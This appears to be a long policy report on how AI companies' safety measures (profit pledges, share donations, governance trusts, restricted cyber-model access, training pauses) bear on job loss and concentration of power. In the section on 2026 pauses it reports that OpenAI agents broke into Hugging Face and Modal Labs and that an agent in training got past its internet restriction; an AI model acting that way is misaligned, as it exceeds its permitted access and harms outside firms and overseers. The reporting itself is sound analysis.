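A cap affects only the company that adopts it. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes a pledge that any AI developer could sign, to donate a significant part of any extremely large future profits. It defines these as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm caused by the AI that generated the profits, which could include job loss.

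A promise to share the gains from AI is much cheaper to make early. Suppose a company sees a one in a thousand chance of ever earning $2 trillion in a year, and promises a fifth of it. If it earns that much, it will owe $400 billion, but the expected cost when it signs is only $400 million. It can also use the promise immediately to win the trust of governments and recruits. A company that waited until it had the profits would have to persuade its shareholders to give up $400 billion they already considered theirs.

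*Democratising AI* (2023) lists the clause as one of several ways to share the profits from AI, and reports a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few companies capture most of the gains. Another goal in the paper is to avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and countries that lag behind. Taxes are poorly suited to this because if Claude takes over the work of a call centre in Manila, most of the tax on Anthropic's profit will go to the United States.

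The clause would pay nothing, however, to workers who lose out in the next few years, because even very successful AI companies don't yet have profits that large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted operating margin on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $1.8 billion. That is an ordinary profit for a large company. A developer can also keep its profits low for years by spending whatever it earns on computing power, and its products could take over a good deal of entry-level work in the meantime.

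### Giving away shares

A promise to donate shares avoids this problem, since shares can be worth a great deal before a company makes much profit. Anthropic has made one such promise and its founders have made another. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $82 billion at the end of the first day's trading.

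The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the same price, the pledges would be worth about $132 billion in total and leave each co-founder with nearly $5 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that roughly 20% of the company is dedicated to public purposes, including a programme that matches employees' donations. The fund and the founders' pledges account for about 13 percentage points of that, so the matching programme must make up most of the rest.

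These promises are very large, but turning them into money will take time. The fund holds almost as many shares as Anthropic sold in the largest public offering in history, and selling them quickly would push down the price. If the fund spent about 5% of its assets a year, as American private foundations generally must, it could spend about $4 billion annually. That would be less than $600 for each of the roughly seven million Americans who are out of work. The fund could do far more for a smaller group, such as young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation.

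The fund has no obligation to help workers. Anthropic mentions the labour market as one example of what it might address, and direct payments to particular groups as one possible method. The founders' pledges could also go to something else, such as malaria nets or research on AI alignment. Both might be excellent uses of the money, but neither would compensate people who lose work to AI, such as translators.

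The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic says this lets it switch between different forms of giving. It also leaves the decisions with Anthropic, which has not yet published the fund's rules or the baseline for adding shares. Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, suggested giving the shares directly to the public instead, which would give each American about $240 worth. Anthropic would then no longer choose the recipients, but $240 would do little for anyone who had lost a salary.

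The fund's value depends on Anthropic's success, so it is only partial insurance against job loss. If employers replace staff with Claude, the fund should grow as more people need help. But if they use a cheaper model from OpenAI or a Chinese developer instead, Anthropic's shares may fall while the same number of people lose their jobs.

### Programmes for workers

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made promises and proposals that concern work more directly. They differ greatly in how far they have got:

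| Measure | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme on labour-market disruption | $200 million | Committed |
| Anthropic's Claude Corps | At least $4 million in grants, plus members' pay | Committed |
| Basic income or shared ownership if AI causes unprecedented unemployment | None yet | Proposed by Anthropic to governments |
| Public wealth fund holding shares in AI companies | None yet | Discussed by Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders |

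The $200 million is for studying the problem as well as addressing it. Anthropic earned about that much revenue every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026, but it is a large sum for research. The Future of Life Institute's grants on power concentration came to at most $4 million. Labour economists already use data from Anthropic's Economic Index, so more such research could improve public policy, though it would not itself retrain workers.

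Claude Corps reaches people sooner. WOKV reports that Anthropic pays Corps members and gives each of at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. The pay directly benefits those who get a place. The free use of Claude may also turn some host organisations into customers, which would benefit Anthropic and could lead those organisations to automate more of their own work.

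The more ambitious ideas depend on governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the main economic difficulty would be sharing the benefits of AI with everyone, since growth would come without special effort. According to Tech Defused, the accompanying policy framework recommends better data on job displacement and incentives for employers to keep workers. If demand for labour fell permanently, the framework would add measures such as a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains.

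Companies rarely propose taxes that they and their founders would have to pay. But Amodei can be fairly confident that no such tax is imminent, and proposing one publicly carries little risk. Anthropic's response if a legislature takes up a specific rate will be much better evidence of how serious it is about the proposal.

The framework ties its responses to national unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, when the rate was 4.3%. These triggers are clear and hard to manipulate, but they would miss most of the damage that economists have tentatively linked to AI so far, because a graduate who settles for work in another field doesn't count as unemployed. Unemployment could stay at 4.3% while the gap for young workers in exposed occupations kept growing. A trigger based on how many people under 25 are getting jobs in those occupations would take effect much sooner.

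In June, OpenAI also listed "widely shared" gains from AI among its goals. According to Fortune (2026), Altman had recently met Sanders to discuss a fund that would give the public a stake in companies such as OpenAI. People would then profit from AI even if it lowered their wages. Such a fund could have a more lasting effect than a donation, because citizens would own the shares and their elected politicians would decide how to spend the income. But nobody has received shares as a result of the meeting.

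Some of these programmes would probably exist even if nobody feared a catastrophe. Companies that sell automation need public goodwill, and other technology firms have paid for training schemes for years. The size of the share donations is harder to explain this way. Few founders of large companies promise to give away 80% of their equity before their shares start trading, and a belief that AI could upend the economy is a plausible reason for these promises. If the shares pay for help that displaced workers would not otherwise have received, concern about existential risk will deserve some credit.

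### Who decides

A company that gives away wealth may still keep its power. Anthropic's main attempt to restrain its management and investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees who own no shares in the company. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's page announcing the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, trustees are paid only for their time and choose their own successors.

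The trust's power is real but indirect. If its trustees decided that Anthropic was doing too little for people who lose their jobs to Claude, they could not order the company to spend more. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can't dismiss Amodei either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace directors until the board had a majority willing to do so.

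Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and in elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of them can decide. If outside shareholders proposed an annual report on the jobs that Anthropic's customers automate, four founders could defeat the proposal even if every outside shareholder voted for it.

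The founders may also be able to get around the trust. The original 2023 design let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, because Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment that might need correcting. Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, interprets the 2026 structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees, who have special shares of their own, vote with them. Employees could refuse, which makes this a stronger check than the founders' vote alone. But they also own ordinary shares, and the company's rapid growth has just made many of them rich.

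Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its first trustees in 2023 included Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. By the time of the share sale, the four trustees came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and the fifth seat was empty. This may be better for workers, since Anthropic expects Bernanke, the economist, to help it respond to AI's effects on employment. Having managed a financial crisis, he can probably do more for them than another alignment researcher could.

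Workers at other companies have no formal influence over any of this. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people materially affected by its conduct, who could plausibly include a laid-off clerk. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that this legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone else, which was one of its reasons for creating the trust.

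The company argues that control by outside investors would be worse. It warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission, and majority shareholders could stop it from doing so. This is a good argument if the founders' judgement stays sound. It is weaker against the danger Davidson and his co-authors describe, that a small group controlling the most capable AI uses it to gain power. Protecting the company from investors removes one of the few outside checks on such a group. The trust adds another check, but it has not been tested in a serious dispute.

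Founders also control companies that don't focus on extinction risk. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, which can give founders more votes than other shareholders, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. If Google or Meta had earned Anthropic's revenue instead, a few founders would still have had control, and no trust would have chosen most of the directors.

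The founders' donations will not reduce their control, because their special share has no economic value and they can keep their say over it even after giving away 98% of their other shares. The special share disappears only after the number of founders in the arrangement, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the board after that. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, so outside shareholders would need several elections to replace even the minority of directors they could vote on.

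## Restricting access to powerful models

The founders of Anthropic and the managers of OpenAI and Google decide who may use their companies' most capable models. In 2026 each company withheld some capability because criminals or hostile states could do great damage with it. No other measure to prevent catastrophe conflicts so directly with spreading power, because a company that keeps a capability from criminals usually keeps it from small firms, universities and most governments too.

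### The first to get access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It expected partners to share what they learned where they could.

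In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a hospital system in a country of ten million could hardly affect that many. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new organisations, but sources identified 14 of the countries to the Financial Times. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reproduces the list, which includes India, Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe, but no country in Africa or Latin America.

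OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous skills more tightly than the model itself. Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. On 3 September a limited set of organisations received it, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber features, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not tell Fortune (2026) which companies these were. It said that approved defenders in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its security programme, would get the features next.

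Google's restriction was the shortest. The company gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders and early testers on 30 September and opened it to developers, businesses and subscribers on 13 October, as Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026) reports. A version without cyber guardrails is still limited to vetted partners, although Google is admitting hundreds more, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

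These companies would probably have restricted access somewhat even if none of their staff had feared an AI catastrophe. Security researchers have long told a program's maintainers about a flaw before telling the public, and a company whose product helped someone black out a city would face lawsuits. Limiting access is also good publicity. In April, some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, and it filed for its share sale the day before the June expansion. But companies that tested the model have since confirmed its abilities. Concern about catastrophe probably made the restrictions stricter and earlier than they would have been, but it doesn't account for the whole difference between restricted and open release.

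### What the excluded lost

Mythos Preview's partners learned where their own systems were weak. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Banks, regulators and governments outside the United States asked for access, or at least for briefings on what the model had found.

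Organizations without access lost less than this suggests, because much of the world runs the same software. For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system often used for firewalls, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers fixed the flaw, which protects everyone who installs the update. A regional hospital therefore benefits when someone else scans the operating system its computers use, but nobody else will scan the booking system a local contractor wrote for it years ago.

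The commercial loss from restricting access is harder to spread evenly. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were launch partners, so they could use Mythos Preview while their smaller competitors could not buy it. The model also had the highest scores of any on a range of programming tests, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose dominance already worries competition authorities, could try it months before a start-up could. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from IAPS, a policy institute that wants governments to treat such models as an urgent security risk, describes the programme as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies.

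Self-employed security testers lose most clearly. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access to its models' cyber abilities, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. The company measured what difference the tiers make by running Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated attacks. Help Net Security gives the results, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) the conditions:

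| Tier | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Not needed | None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| Specialized | Organisations only | None | not given | not given |

The low scores in the second row are intended, since the Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws rather than staging attacks. But companies pay testers to stage attacks, and a freelance tester now competes with firms whose staff have a tool she can't get, at least from Anthropic.

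OpenAI's tiers differ just as sharply. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an internal test with requests such as chaining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95% of these requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI does consider individuals as well as organisations for its programme. Nobody has measured whether freelance testers have lost work, so the harm to them is plausible but unobserved.

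Most other workers gain nothing from these restrictions, because a filter that stops a model from writing malware does not stop it from doing the work of an illustrator or data analyst. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic built for broader release, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2 but has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, while its predecessor scored 17.9%, though these are the company's figures for its own product.

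### How long the head start lasted

Access has widened considerably since the spring, at very different speeds:

| What the company restricted | First access | Wider access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, for ordinary use | 30 September | Paying customers, 13 October | 13 days |
| Mythos-level AI, for ordinary use | 7 April | Users of Fable 5, by 12 June | About two months |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | All Daybreak Red customers, 5 November | Nearly three months |
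| Mythos models, for security work | 7 April | Individuals can apply from 6 October | Six months |

One intermediate step came in August, when Anthropic let its business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code through a separate product, Claude Security, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The price has also fallen. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost after the free credits.

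But each new model starts the process again. On the day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole upper tier, it released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group within that tier. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* says the tier's remaining customers will get it over the following weeks. A firm outside the small group may always be one model behind, even if it never waits long for any single model.

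Open-weight models limit how much these restrictions matter. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, so developers can withhold a general ability from the public for roughly that long before a comparable one is free to download. A short lag makes restrictions less harmful to the distribution of power, because the companies with access have a shorter lead, but also less useful for safety, because defenders have less time to repair their systems.

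If the same lag applied to hacking, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have been available for download in early August, two months before an independent researcher could apply for a Mythos model. Attackers would have had it before many defenders. Some security researchers already say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

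Epoch's figure is for general ability, though, and the lag in hacking may be longer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If that forecast is right, independent researchers got access to such a model before most attackers, but not long before.

### Proposals that go further

The 2026 restrictions were mostly voluntary and covered a few skills. People who worry about catastrophe have proposed four broader measures, each of which would keep powerful AI in fewer hands for longer.

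Under a **licensing** system, a company would need the government's permission to train or release a model above some level of capability. Sam Altman suggested this to the US Senate in 2023. Regulators could block a dangerous release, whereas California's SB 53 mainly makes developers describe their precautions. But a start-up would need to satisfy the regulator before it had any income.

**Limits on open weights** would stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. The argument for them is that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and users can train away its refusals. But universities, small firms and poorer countries would lose the models that best protect them from dependence on American companies. Those models also keep them no more than four months behind everyone else.

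**Chip export controls** work at an earlier stage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 so that Chinese companies have less computing power for training and running models. The controls are meant to preserve the US lead, whatever their effect on safety. They may also affect people elsewhere, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

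The most concentrated arrangement would be a single state-led project. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as humans through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Companies inside one project would have no reason to cut corners to beat each other, and one security team could guard the results. But customers could no longer turn to a competitor, and whoever controlled the project would have no domestic rival. All the routes to an AI-enabled coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe would become easier.

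The US government can already cut off access to powerful models. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could comply quickly only by switching both models off for everyone. The government did not explain the danger in its letter. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

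In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. For a company in Seoul that had built its customer service on Fable 5, the episode showed that a letter from Washington could cut off its access despite its contract.

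### The danger of a permanent gatekeeper

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote about concentrated control of AI in an August 2026 essay. Meta has given away model weights for years and would lose from limits on doing so, which is a reason to examine his position carefully but not to dismiss it. People who depend on a few organisations for access to the most capable AI also depend on those organisations' goodwill. A company or country denied access to a model can't easily check whether it is as dangerous as the organisation restricting it claims, because checking would require using the model.

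Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a related criticism. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", by which he means that its strategies tend to increase its own power, even if its members don't want power for its own sake. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and keeping research and model weights from the public. An outsider sees the same behaviour from a group that restricts AI to protect humanity as from one that restricts it to get rich, and will reasonably resist both.

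Staged releases fit this description well. Anthropic may be entirely sincere about its cyber restrictions, but they also gave Amazon and Google, its cloud partners and investors, early access to its best model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presents the company's programme as a way to arm defenders before attackers catch up. According to Fortune, OpenAI also regards cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

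The most serious objection to restricting access is that it could give a government permanent power. To enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous models, governments would have to know who owns large numbers of chips and what they run on them. A government with that knowledge could also stop its opponents from building anything that might threaten its rule. Earlier dictatorships eventually lost wars, ran out of money or faced soldiers who refused orders. A dictatorship that alone had advanced AI might avoid all three. People who support restrictions because they fear irreversible outcomes therefore have reason to ask how the restrictions would end.

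### When wide access is worse

The best argument for restrictions is that some technologies make attack much easier than defence. In 2019, Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave. If everyone in that world knew how, some people would destroy cities until somebody stopped them, and power would not stay equal for long.

A little arithmetic shows why the number of users matters so much. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

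1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose *p* is one in a million. If 200 organisations each have 75 users, the most that Anthropic's Red Team tier allows, the chance that at least one of these 15,000 people uses the model for an attack is about 1.5%. With ten million users, it is above 99.99%. Vetting should also lower *p*, since a company with background checks and a reputation to lose is less likely to attack a power grid than an anonymous stranger.

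However, *p* also depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. If ten million users include the people who maintain the power grid, and the same model helps them repair it, most attacks will fail. Wide access is safer than restricted access whenever it strengthens defence faster than it adds attackers.

This may eventually happen for software. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and once someone has written a repair, every user can install it. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, produced working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, and cost $1.2 million according to the TechCrunch report. That is about $1,300 per flaw, which is cheap for both defenders and criminal gangs. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. A few months' head start is valuable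 while many flaws remain unrepaired, and becomes less valuable as the repairs are finished.

Defenses against biological attacks take longer to put in place than software fixes. A vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture even when AI designs it in a day, and it can't be given to billions of people overnight. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the case for restricting that ability would remain strong long after defenders had repaired their software. That case would justify withholding only that ability, not the model's skill at programming or accounting.

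Wide access could end up concentrating power more than restriction would. If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people, voters would probably accept emergency rule, surveillance and state control of AI, and governments rarely give up such powers quickly. 80,000 Hours, which warns about extreme concentration of power, concedes that some concentration could reduce other risks. With fewer developers, there would be less racing and fewer places to steal a model from.

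That is a good argument for narrow limits that end when defenders have caught up. It is a weaker argument for a single state project or a permanent ban on open weights, because either would replace a danger people can measure and fix with one they might not be able to reverse.

### Designs that aim at both

Delaying general release is the best-tested compromise. Google opened general access to Argon after 13 days, and Anthropic took about two months to turn Mythos-level AI into a product with safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the purpose as giving defenders such as governments, hospitals and phone companies a head start. Neither delay looks long enough to make a company permanently dominant. A delay is much easier to accept if everyone knows when it will end, but when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it had no plans for general release.

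Companies can also share a model's benefits without giving people access to it. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and later announced $35 million in credits for similar work. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux flaws to the maintainers and proposed a repair for each. Anyone who runs the repaired software benefits, including people who would never pass the vetting for access. This doesn't reduce the commercial advantage of early access, but it lessens the main safety drawback of restricting access, at no risk.

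Published criteria improve on the unexplained lists of the spring because a small firm in Nairobi, for example, can now at least find out why it might be refused. Under Anthropic's October rules, a small testing firm can show as credentials either a recent official credit for discovering a flaw or a year-old registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. It also needs basic security measures, such as background checks. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

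But Anthropic still writes the criteria and judges the applications, and it may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. Security firms also need its approval for every product or service they sell that uses the restricted abilities. Since Anthropic sells its own security product, it is deciding which of its potential competitors may use its best technology, and they can't be sure that it decides fairly.

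The US government is the only outside body that oversees access, and Illinois's planned audits will not cover it. The government helps Anthropic review every application for the highest tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software. This restrains the company, but it also gives one state a say over which foreign organisations can test their own infrastructure with the best tools. After the June order, many of those organisations may not find this reassuring.

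Public computing is the least tested of these designs, since CalCompute still has no budget. A public computer would spread access to restricted models only if developers had to make their models available on it. Perhaps a body that neither the developers nor any single government controlled could supervise this.

In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent organisation bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for large security projects in the medium term. In October, it instead merged Project Glasswing into its own verification programme.

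## Slowing AI development

A slowdown would make everyone wait for the next model, while staged access makes only some users wait for a model that already exists. People who fear a catastrophe want that time for safety research, but it could also give workers time to retrain and governments time to restrain AI companies. Whether workers and governments would gain that time depends on what slows down, because a company can stop training new models and still sell the existing ones to every employer that wants them.

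### What people have asked for

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. In arguing for the pause, the signatories asked whether we should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders. They also wanted well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption from AI.

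In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The demand itself mentions neither jobs nor power. But The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that the signatories warned of mass unemployment and the loss of freedom and human control.

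"Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026, is much more cautious. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they say that society may need more time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They don't mention jobs or the concentration of power. By one rough count, the signatories included almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

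Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He names "serious economic disruption" as one of AI's risks, but wants developers to use the extra time mainly to make their models safer.

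Some local campaigns call for a different kind of slowdown, a moratorium on new data centres. Companies need data centres to run models for customers as well as to train new ones, so a moratorium over a large enough area could make automation more expensive. A ban in one town would probably just move construction to another. Many campaigners care more about electricity bills than about the risk of extinction from AI.

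| Proposal | What would slow down | Job loss | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4, for six months | Mentioned | Objects to unelected technology leaders deciding |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not in the demand, but in the signatories' warnings | Signatories warn of lost freedom and control |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
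| Amodei's essay | Improvement of frontier models | "Serious economic disruption" | Warns against leaving AI to authoritarian powers |
| Data-centre moratoria | Construction of computing capacity | Depends on the campaign | Depends on the campaign |

A proposal to slow AI development does not protect jobs just by mentioning them. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Anyone who expects a slowdown to help workers also has to explain how the time would be used. Of these proposals, the 2023 letter probably came closest to doing so, because it called for new institutions.

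### The pauses of 2026

Companies have already paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause was short and partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company suspended reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

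On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Within days, the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The company released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, which suggests that at least some of this work had restarted by then.

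None of these pauses took the companies' main products off the market. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra at the end of September. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but launched the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol days after announcing its second pause. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the quarter when it announced its pause.

The pauses may have delayed later models a little. Even if AI caused all of the recent widening in young workers' employment gap, and a two-week pause delayed AI's effects by a full two weeks, the gap would be smaller by less than 0.2 percentage points. The pauses also can't be credited entirely to fear of extinction, because any company whose software had just broken into other firms would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate.

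Mowshowitz expects that AI companies would sell more if they moved staff from improving capabilities to alignment, and considers this a benefit for everyone. But someone whose employer has held back from automating only because the models are unreliable would lose her job sooner, even though the move would slow capabilities research.

### When a delay helps workers

Suppose, for illustration, that AI will displace six million workers, and one million of them can find new work each year. If AI displaces them evenly over two years, three million lose their jobs each year and one million find new ones, so unemployment rises to four million. It takes another four years to fall to zero. In total, the workers spend 12 million person-years out of work.

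If *N* is the number of displaced workers, *r* the number who find work each year and *D* the number of years over which the displacement happens, then

person-years of unemployment = ½ × (*N*/*r*) × (*N* − *rD*)

as long as *rD* is not greater than *N*. In the first case this is ½ × 6 × 4 = 12 million. If the displacement takes six years, one million people lose their jobs each year, one million find new ones, and there is no lasting unemployment at all.

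| What happens | Peak unemployment | Person-years out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement over two years | 4 million | 12 million |
| The same, starting a year later | 4 million | 12 million |
| A year later, after preparation that lets 1.5 million find work each year | 3 million | 6 million |
| Two one-year waves, with two years between them | 2 million | 6 million |
| A year later, but all within one year | 5 million | 15 million |
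| Displacement over six years | None | None |

If job losses from AI only start a year later, people benefit from another year of wages, but then the same number lose their jobs at the same speed. The delay reduces later unemployment only if somebody uses the time, for example to expand retraining or help people move to places with more jobs.

A gap between two waves of displacement would help even if nobody prepared, because workers displaced in the first wave would have time to find new jobs before the second began. A pause in training could create such a gap if each generation of models replaced a different group of workers and employers had finished adopting one generation before the next arrived. But many firms are still working out how to use the models they already have, so they would keep automating throughout the pause and there would be no gap between the waves.

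In the fifth and worst case, researchers keep making discoveries during a pause and companies release all the results at once afterwards. Workers could then end up worse off than if nobody had paused. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is giving only his own views, warns that restraint could create this kind of "overhang", in which progress accumulates and then hits a society that has not adapted to it. Christiano made a similar argument about holding back RLHF.

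Workers change jobs more slowly than in the example. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) estimate in *Optimal Gradualism* that American workers in routine jobs, which earlier machines could automate, moved to unaffected work at only 2.7% a year. At that rate, half of them would still be in the affected jobs after about 26 years. No plausible pause in AI training would last nearly that long.

### Taxing automation or slowing research

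Lehr and Restrepo ask whether governments should make such transitions more gradual. In their model, displaced workers stay employed but compete with a machine, and their wage falls to whatever the machine costs. If the machine can do for 80 cents what a data-entry clerk used to do for a dollar, her wage falls by 20%. A 10% tax on using the machine raises both its cost and her wage to 88 cents. The government can also share out the revenue.

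The tax should be highest when the machine pushes wages down sharply, the affected workers have had to cut their spending a lot, and few of them have moved to other work. It should fall to zero as they move. For the automation of routine jobs in the United States, Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to about 1% by 2020. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12% over the first 15 years. With the tax, they would have lost nothing over their lifetimes and might have gained slightly.

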